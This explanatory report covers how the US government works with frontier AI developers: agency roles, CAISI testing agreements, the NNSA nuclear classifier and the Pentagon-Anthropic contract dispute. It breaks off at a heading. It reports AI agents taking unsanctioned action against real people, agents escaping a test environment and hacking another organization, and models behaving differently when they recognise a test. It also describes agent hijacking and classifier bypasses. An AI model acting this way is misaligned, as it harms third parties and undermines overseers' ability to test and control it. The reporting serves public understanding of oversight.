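# How the US government works with frontier AI developers on security and access to computing power

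## The agencies, the companies and the computing they depend on

Since 2023 the US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary cooperation from the companies that build the most capable AI models. Agencies test models under agreements that the companies chose to sign, buy them under contracts, and occasionally press a company to hold one back. The government also has things the companies want, such as land for data centers and help against spies. Very little of this rests on rules that Congress wrote for AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance, in remarks on September 29, 2026, praised the current administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

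### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is nearly always a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and can write code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that train these models, called developers, are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, which is one reason spies want them.

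Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models. Training a model can keep thousands of chips busy for months, and the developer then needs more compute to run the finished model for its users. Data centers are harder to copy or hide than software because each one sits on a particular piece of land, draws a great deal of power, and holds chips that only a few firms can make. A government can therefore help developers get compute or restrict their access to it.

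An AI model that finds security flaws is as valuable to people attacking a network as to those defending it, so officials want to hear about such flaws early, and they depend on the companies to tell them. On December 5, 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had announced that leading AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

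The agencies also depend on the companies for the models. In his half of *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the national security enterprise "runs on AI infrastructure it does not own." Cloud companies built the data centers and the developers built the models. The government is a very large customer, but it can't make the models itself.

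### The federal bodies

No single agency is in charge of AI security. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an inventory from June 2026, covers more than a dozen offices. It warns that the lineup can change quickly, and the lineup has since changed.

CAISI, the civilian tester, is a center inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and since autumn 2026 has officially been CAISSI, because the administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The center's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists its tasks, which include signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of models, with a focus on hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons.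 None of the listed tasks lets it stop a release. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and reported that it had no permanent head and no longer published its research. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could soften the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring it money.

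The NSA, the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, handles the classified work. Under EO 14409, the June 2026 executive order on voluntary review of models before release, its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Its AI Security Center works with willing companies on protecting their technology. Horizon notes that OpenAI and others have argued for giving evaluation to a civilian agency. They have a point, since the NSA also gathers intelligence by getting into foreign systems and so has its own uses for a model that hacks well. But the NSA has one of the government's strongest technical cyber staffs, while CAISI, a civilian agency, has too small a budget to buy many chips.

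The Pentagon as a whole (officially also the Department of War since September 2025) matters mainly because it buys from developers and funds research. It can sign or end contracts with developers. It can also formally find that a supplier endangers government systems, which bars or limits the company's federal business.

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Congress created in 2021, is a White House office with a few dozen staff that coordinates cyber policy across agencies. Horizon cites reporting that it led much of the drafting of EO 14409. But Lawfare, a publication on national security law, doubted that ONCD was driving the administration's response to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed officials in the spring of 2026. The most visible official then was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who called in the heads of the largest banks on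 the day Anthropic announced the model. The Treasury has long been responsible for protecting the financial system, and EO 14409 also put it in charge of a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate finding software flaws and delivering fixes.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of the Department of Homeland Security. It can issue binding directives only to civilian federal agencies, about their own systems. It can offer advice and tools to organizations such as power companies and hospitals, but how much it can offer is doubtful. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that CISA has lost a third of its staff and has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and that the White House has proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget.

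Several of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after the nuclear arsenal, oversees three of the labs: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. These three labs have classified facilities and experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they can run tests that a civilian office can't.

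Besides CAISI, the Commerce Department includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. For years these controls covered chips and the equipment for making them. In June 2026, Horizon reports, Commerce used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model.

The newest body, the "Super Intelligence Force", sits above all of these, at least formally. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, to coordinate the federal effort on AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

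### How binding each instrument is

A company that breaks a public pledge mostly faces embarrassment. When Trump asked the leading AI companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, his administration did not explain how it would check on them, ABC News reported.

A research agreement goes further by setting out in a signed document who may see what, under what confidentiality, and what happens to the results. CAISI has agreements of this kind with developers. A company can usually withdraw from one if it no longer wants to take part. A contract involves money and can be enforced in court, but it covers only what the two sides wrote into it, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell.

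An executive order is the president's written instruction to the agencies under him. It binds those agencies, but it binds a private company only where a statute already lets the president give that company orders. EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets deadlines of 30 and 60 days for agencies but offers developers a "voluntary framework". Under its terms, the section on frontier models may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, and nobody gains a right to enforce the order in court. A presidential memorandum works in much the same way and often deals with national security, in which case parts may stay secret. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, is addressed to officials and affects companies through the contracts those officials then write.

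A statute is an act of Congress that binds everyone it covers until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. Members of Congress had introduced bills to require testing of certain models before release, but when the Congressional Research Service published *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026, lawmakers were still weighing whether to have federal requirements at all.

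The government has come closest to imposing a general duty on AI developers with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 required developers to test powerful models and report to the government. As the Mercatus Center at George Mason University pointed out, Biden relied for authority on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about supplying the nation's defense. The section also called for cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report when a foreign customer used their machines for a large training run that could produce a model useful for hacking.

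The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) defined "large" with a provisional two-part test, to apply until the Commerce Department worked out a better one. Training the model had to take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), and it had to happen on a cluster of machines in one data center, with links between them faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would cross the first threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their theoretical peak and would take longer. A cloud company can count operations without knowing what the model can do, but a smaller model may turn out to be better at hacking. EO 14409 instead measures hacking ability directly, but outsiders can't see its threshold.

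Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, 2025. Its reporting requirement had lasted less than fifteen months, and EO 14409 does not restore it. The Defense Production Act itself remains, since a president cannot repeal a statute.

### What "voluntary" means when the government is a customer

In these documents, "voluntary" means that no law punishes a company for refusing. Refusing can still hurt a company's business, because the agency inviting it to share a model belongs to the same government that buys models, controls exports and can declare a supplier a risk.

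NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. It also requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially change a deployed system without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz both interpret these terms in light of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. Nguyen also describes equally deliberate rewards: lucrative contracts, shared intelligence about threats, and help against rivals who copy a model's abilities by training on its answers.

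Outside the voluntary scheme, the government can also compel developers to act. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect companies' willingness to comply. A developer might cooperate more to avoid another such demand, or it might show the government less.

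The companies have leverage too, because an agency that drops a leading developer loses its models. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the United States gains from depriving itself of the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. The government has responded by quickly signing up several competing developers, so that losing any one hurts less. A company's freedom to refuse therefore depends a lot on how much federal business it has and whether a rival can replace it.

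### Four things "compute access" can mean

People use the phrase for arrangements that have little in common.

| Meaning | Whose machines | What changes hands | Who decides for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits for a company's own data center | The company's | A site and permission to build | The agency that holds the land, such as the Energy Department |
| A company's model running on government machines | The government's | Use of the model, often on secret data | The agency or laboratory that runs the machines |
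| Government machines shared with companies or researchers | The government's | Computing time | Mainly the Energy Department and its laboratories |
| Influence over who can buy chips or gets served first | Private sellers' and buyers' | A place in the queue, or a refusal | Commerce for exports; the president under the Defense Production Act |

A developer can have one of these arrangements and get nothing from the others. If a national laboratory installs a company's model on a classified supercomputer, the laboratory's scientists gain a tool and the company gains a customer and perhaps some prestige, but the company gets no extra chips for training its next model. A lease on federal land doesn't include chips either, so the tenant still has to buy them in the same market as everyone else.

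Companies can also supply computing to the government. The Genesis Mission is a federal program, centered on the Energy Department and its laboratories, that uses AI and government data for scientific discovery. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, reported that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to its consortium. The national security agencies are also worried about having enough compute. NSPM-11 orders a "compute roadmap" to make sure they can run advanced AI, and the plans include new high-security facilities.

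### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the Biden White House.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signs EO 14110.
- August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute signs testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- January 2025: Biden signs an order on building AI infrastructure, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on January 17. Trump takes office on January 20 and revokes EO 14110.
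- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a shift of focus toward the potential of commercial AI, with work on security testing continuing.
- July 2025: Trump releases his AI Action Plan, which calls for removing burdensome regulation.
- November 24, 2025: Trump signs the order creating the Genesis Mission, as Beaumont (2025) reported for the Associated Press.
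- December 2025: Trump signs an order against what he regards as a costly patchwork of state AI laws, one of the steps in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- April 2026: Vance and Bessent question the heads of major AI and technology companies about model security, shortly before Anthropic releases Claude Mythos to a limited group.
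- June 2026: Trump signs EO 14409 on June 2 and NSPM-11 on June 5.
- August 2026: The White House finalizes its framework for testing frontier models but does not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- September 29, 2026: The White House unveils a voluntary accord with AI companies. On the same day Trump orders a change in official vocabulary, announced in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).
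- October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, and companies commit $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium.
- December 2026: The NSA urges a faster move to new encryption standards on December 2. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their part in the discovery on December 5.

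## Government testing of models under agreements with five developers

### The agreements and what is public about them

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first testing agreements with developers on August 29, 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements also covered joint research on how to measure models' abilities and dangers and how to reduce the dangers. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart (now the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

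Both agreements continued under the Trump administration. After the institute became CAISI in June 2025, it renegotiated them to fit instructions from the commerce secretary and Trump's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Their purpose also changed. NIST's 2024 announcement described safety research across a range of risks, while the 2026 announcement describes national security and the state of international AI competition and does not use the word "safety".

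The second announcement, on May 5, 2026, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. Neither announcement included Meta. The Commerce Department took the second one down within a week. Reuters reported on May 11 that the announcement's old address showed an error message and later redirected to CAISI's home page. *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from late August 2026, cites sources who said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order that Trump was planning to sign. The testing seems to have continued, according to two people familiar with CAISI's work who spoke in July to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, for its article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

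NIST's announcements summarize the agreements but don't include their full text. They leave out how long CAISI gets with a model before release, what it may keep afterwards and how a company can withdraw. They also leave the scope unclear. In *After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Rosen and Covino had to infer from the phrase "pre-deployment" that the agreements cover only models a company intends to release.

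The companies have provided a few more details. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* focuses mostly on method. Microsoft and NIST will develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The five agreements may therefore differ quite a lot in what they require of each company.

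### How a test works

Testers first need access to a developer's systems, and the most detailed public description of that access is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which covers about a year of work with the two institutes. Anthropic gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards before they went live, and several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully protected. It also gave them documents on how the safeguards work, which weaknesses it already knew about and exactly which requests its models should refuse. The testers could see the scores that Anthropic's classifiers, AI programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, gave to each attempted attack. They could use these scores to tell whether a failed attack had nearly worked.

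NIST reports that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these versions gives testers an idea of how much harm a model could enable if its safeguards failed. If a fully protected model refuses to help with a chemical weapon, the tester learns that the refusal works but almost nothing about what the model can do without it. Somebody may later find a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, or may steal the weights and train the refusals away. Anthropic adds, more practically, that testers can work out an attack on a model with no defenses and then refine it step by step against models with stronger defenses.

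Some of CAISI's tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Outside firms now help write them. In October 2026, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published DualChem, its first benchmark made in partnership with the center. DualChem should help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Another method is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. The center's draft guidance on uplift studies, listed among its publications by NIST, is open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

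None of these methods is settled. Rosen and Covino note that models increasingly show signs of knowing when they are being tested, and that benchmarks can go out of date as fast as models improve. They also think evaluators tend to underrate how much a model gains from the software and tools built around it. If they are right, a low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence than a high one, because the model may have failed only because it lacked better tools or because it recognized the test and behaved more cautiously. The tests can also be hazardous. UK AISI has disclosed that during one of its routine hacking evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

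Testing has to be classified when the questions or the correct answers are secret. For example, someone checking a model's description of part of a nuclear weapon has to know the right answer, and few people outside government do. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave CNN the related example of testing whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. NIST says that the agreements support testing in classified environments. Experts from across the government can take part in evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. It is less clear how much classified testing CAISI can do. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, urged the government to secure access for CAISI to classified computers that can run frontier evaluations, which suggests that CAISI's access was limited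 at the time.

CAISI then sends its findings to the developer, which can fix the problems and let CAISI test the model again. Anthropic says it was in touch with the government testers every day during critical phases. Under these agreements, the developer decides whether to release the model, even if CAISI has warned that it is dangerous. Other parts of the government might step in, but they would need a separate legal power.

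By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some of state-of-the-art models that had not yet been released. The total is hard to interpret because NIST combines tests done before and after release and doesn't break them down by company or depth. A quick benchmark run takes far less work than spending several weeks trying to break a model's safeguards.

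The public sees only a small part of this work, and the recent findings it can read are more about Chinese models than about the ones most Americans use. Most of the models named in recent assessments on NIST's list are Chinese, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A joint assessment with UK AISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trails the leading American models at hacking. Chinese developers have no agreement with CAISI that might make it more discreet, and anyone can download and test these models. The older entries on the list include a joint British and American test of a model before its release. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, but the ban must have been partial or temporary, because the list includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released only on August 14.

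### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The best-documented success of the agreements was CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and works on a computer for its user, in the summer of 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's specialists used early access to learn how the system was built, and attacked the product after OpenAI had released it.

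CAISI's team found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and could have posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections stood in the way. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's, and got past the protections about half the time. The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

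With a success rate of one half, someone who makes three independent attempts has about an 88% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.5³). OpenAI did not say how many attempts its figure is based on, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

This was a real result that required people who understood both ordinary computer security and language models. It is weaker as evidence for testing before release, because the flaws had already reached the public by the time CAISI found them. CAISI did use its early access to learn how the product worked. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work with an institute can go deeper than a one-off evaluation before a launch.

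CAISI and UK AISI tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect jailbreaks, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic released the models, and kept testing afterwards. They found a range of ways around the classifiers. Anthropic patched several individually, but one attack worked so broadly that the company restructured its safeguards. Anthropic credits CAISI and UK AISI jointly, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this work CAISI did.

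The companies wrote these accounts about problems they had already fixed, and a company has less reason to write about a warning it ignored. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) supports the accounts, but it cites the companies' own posts for the details, and CAISI was also vouching for its own work. Still, the accounts are specific and rather embarrassing in places, which makes them easier to believe.

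### The classifier for questions about nuclear weapons

Developers work with agencies other than CAISI. Anthropic has partnered since April 2024 with NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency. For a year NNSA staff probed Claude in a secure environment to see whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In 2025 the two sides used what they had learned to build a classifier that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic has published an account of how they built the classifier.

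Much of what NNSA knows about weapons is classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could share everything with the other. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. To test it, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process.

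In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. These three figures are enough to work out the mix of prompts. Every mistake was a missed worrying prompt, so if *p* is the share of worrying prompts in the set, then

0.052 × *p* = 0.038

and *p* is about 0.73. If there were 300 prompts, roughly 220 of them were worrying and only 80 or so were benign.

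Eighty benign prompts are too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still get through 80 of them without a mistake about 45% of the time. A 1% rate would matter a great deal in practice, because almost everyone who talks to Claude about nuclear technology has an innocent reason. If 100 in every 100,000 conversations were worrying, the classifier would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so around nine in ten flags would be mistakes. Anthropic also tuned the classifier over several rounds, and if the final figures come from prompts it had already used for tuning, they will somewhat overstate its accuracy.

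Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic, where it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Another system then summarized many flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to recognize these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers (staff whose job is to attack the company's systems). They were sending worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, which made this a decent, though accidental, blind test. Anthropic published no detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic. A detection rate would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many worrying conversations the classifier missed.

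The classifier works reasonably well as a first filter, but the test can't support Anthropic's claim that it strikes the right balance. How NNSA and Anthropic built it may matter more than its score. NNSA gave Anthropic useful knowledge drawn from secret work without revealing the secrets, and Anthropic didn't have to give the government its users' messages. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, so that other developers could copy it.

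### No duty to take part and no power to block

Critics of the agreements usually start by noting that they are voluntary. Transformer pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. Rosen and Covino call the testing of companies' internal models "voluntary and uneven." The agreements also work least well with developers that are in a hurry or have something to hide, because they have the most reason to hold a model back from the testers.

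Defenders reply that a company will show a partner things it would not show an inspector. Congress could order a developer to deliver a model by a certain date, but it would have a harder time ordering the developer's engineers to explain where they think the safeguards are weak, or to build special versions of a model whenever a tester has a new idea. Anthropic and OpenAI both say this kind of help allowed the institutes to find the flaws they found. The nuclear classifier suggests that partnership also makes the government more willing to share, since NNSA shared its list only after a year of working with Anthropic.

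This argument has merit, but it doesn't show that access has to stay voluntary. Microsoft, for example, argues that testing for national security risks must be a joint effort because governments have expertise that companies lack. That is an equally good reason for the government to be involved if the law requires testing. A company could also offer more access than the legal minimum. Some companies might well become more guarded if CAISI became a regulator, but the United States hasn't tried this, so the size of that effect is unknown.

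OpenAI, which has had an agreement longer than almost any other developer, thinks voluntary testing is not enough and wants Congress to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and skill to do it. Under its proposal, CAISI would recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide, publish the findings and explain how it responded to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

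A company's proposal for a regulator that can't stop it naturally invites suspicion. The deadline matters most, because an agency with too few people would finish its tests late and the models would come out anyway. But a power to block releases would also create problems. The agency would come under heavy pressure from the companies and the White House, and if it were slow, it would hold up useful products along with dangerous ones. It would also need a standard for how much danger is too much, and the science of testing can't yet provide a good one. Publishing the findings would be a compromise. A company could still release a model that CAISI thought unsafe, but customers, reporters and courts would know. Under the current agreements, the public may never learn that CAISI objected.

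CAISI, the government's best source of technical advice on frontier models, had little effect on the biggest decisions about them in 2026. The government restricted models that year using powers and people outside CAISI. Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions to put export controls on Anthropic's models and to delay one of OpenAI's, even though it seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the company took the model offline.

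### Models that stay inside the company

Testing before release comes too late for some risks. Rosen and Covino note that developers usually use their most advanced models internally first and never release some of them. These internal models are often more capable than any the public can use. They might help an employee do harm, sabotage the company's work, or escape the staff's control, even if the company never deploys them in the sense the agreements seem to mean.

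In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a system of AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked into another organization, and Anthropic and Meta then reported similar incidents, as Gold recounted. An evaluation timed to a public launch would not have protected the victims, because the harm came from the developers' own testing.

NIST has said that CAISI tested state-of-the-art models that "remain unreleased." Some of these may have been internal models with no launch date, and others may have been awaiting launch. Either way, CAISI saw them because a developer chose to show them. The government likewise relied on Anthropic and OpenAI to report the encryption weaknesses announced in December 2026.

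Rosen and Covino want CAISI to negotiate agreements that explicitly cover internal models, and to test for loss of control and for the ability to automate AI research. OpenAI would instead have outside firms certified by CAISI carry out periodic assessments. These would cover highly capable models in internal use, how the company monitors them, and how much AI is speeding up AI development. Periodic checks fit the problem better, since a model in internal use may not have a launch date that could trigger a test. They would also be more intrusive, because assessors would see research that the company regards as its main advantage over rivals, and a developer might reasonably worry about leaks.

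CAISI has so far responded only with voluntary guidance. Its recent publications include practices for preparing for and handling incidents during training and evaluation, which is where the problems of July 2026 began.

### About thirty people

CAISI has a staff of roughly 30, according to Gold, and UK AISI has about three times as many. CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year. A $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, brings its funding for 2026 to about $15 million, by Transformer's count. UK AISI has almost six times that amount, though the UK produces few frontier models.

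The difference seems to show up in the results. Transformer looked at the system cards (the technical reports released with new models) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI and none to CAISI. This isn't conclusive, because CAISI may have spent its time measuring what the models could do instead of attacking their safeguards, and some of its findings may be too sensitive to publish. But the comparison counts against the idea that CAISI's main problem is a lack of legal power, since UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, yet it gets deep access and finds many flaws. UK AISI does have more money, more people and closer ties to the rest of its government than CAISI does.

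CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in August after about three months, and a Commerce official said the appointment had always been meant to be temporary, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, who had taken over NIST only at the end of June, became CAISI's acting director while continuing to run NIST. ABC News reported in November that he was still acting director.

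CAISI's defenders usually point to the quality of its staff. In July, Transformer described CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, citing Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI and was then CAISI's head of AI safety. By late August, CNN was calling him a former adviser to the center. A team of 30 can do excellent work, as the ChatGPT Agent episode showed, but it can't lose many people like Christiano, and it can't study five companies' models in depth at the rate they now come out. Rosen and Covino estimate that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year.

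### What Congress has done

Congress has not put CAISI's role into law. The center exists because successive commerce secretaries wanted it, and a future secretary could close it or change its job again. The bill that has come closest to giving it a legal basis is the AI Security and Innovation Act, from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee approved the bill on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

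The bill would write CAISI's present duties into law and authorize $20 million for it, twice its regular appropriation. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. Some lawmakers wanted to authorize more, but a House rule kept them under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill would also require a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that, if the bill passed, CAISI could do a little more of its current work and do it a little better.

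Obernolte also drafted a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act, with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorize $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. CAISI would license private auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one, although they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept. By July, Transformer judged that it had almost no chance in that Congress. Obernolte and Trahan have been trying to pass pieces of it separately.

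## The contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

### What the Pentagon bought in 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into the department's work. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same limit that summer. None of the four companies was guaranteed the full amount.

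Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects. Neither side disputes this history, which Judge Rita Lin sets out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

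Claude came with a usage policy listing what customers agreed not to do with it. The military's version of the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person making the decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow the two limits.

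### "Any lawful use"

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it believed a promise to stay within the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The dispute was therefore mostly about who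 would decide on such uses in the future.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose title is now secretary of war, instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have broken a department-wide rule.

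The military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 made the dispute worse. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about the use of its technology in the capture. Michael later wrote that an executive's questions about an operation had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to how it had used Claude.

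Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave an interview to the *New York Times*. Hegseth said, according to news reports, that the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on supplying the nation's defense, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. On February 26 Amodei wrote publicly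 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### What the designation stopped

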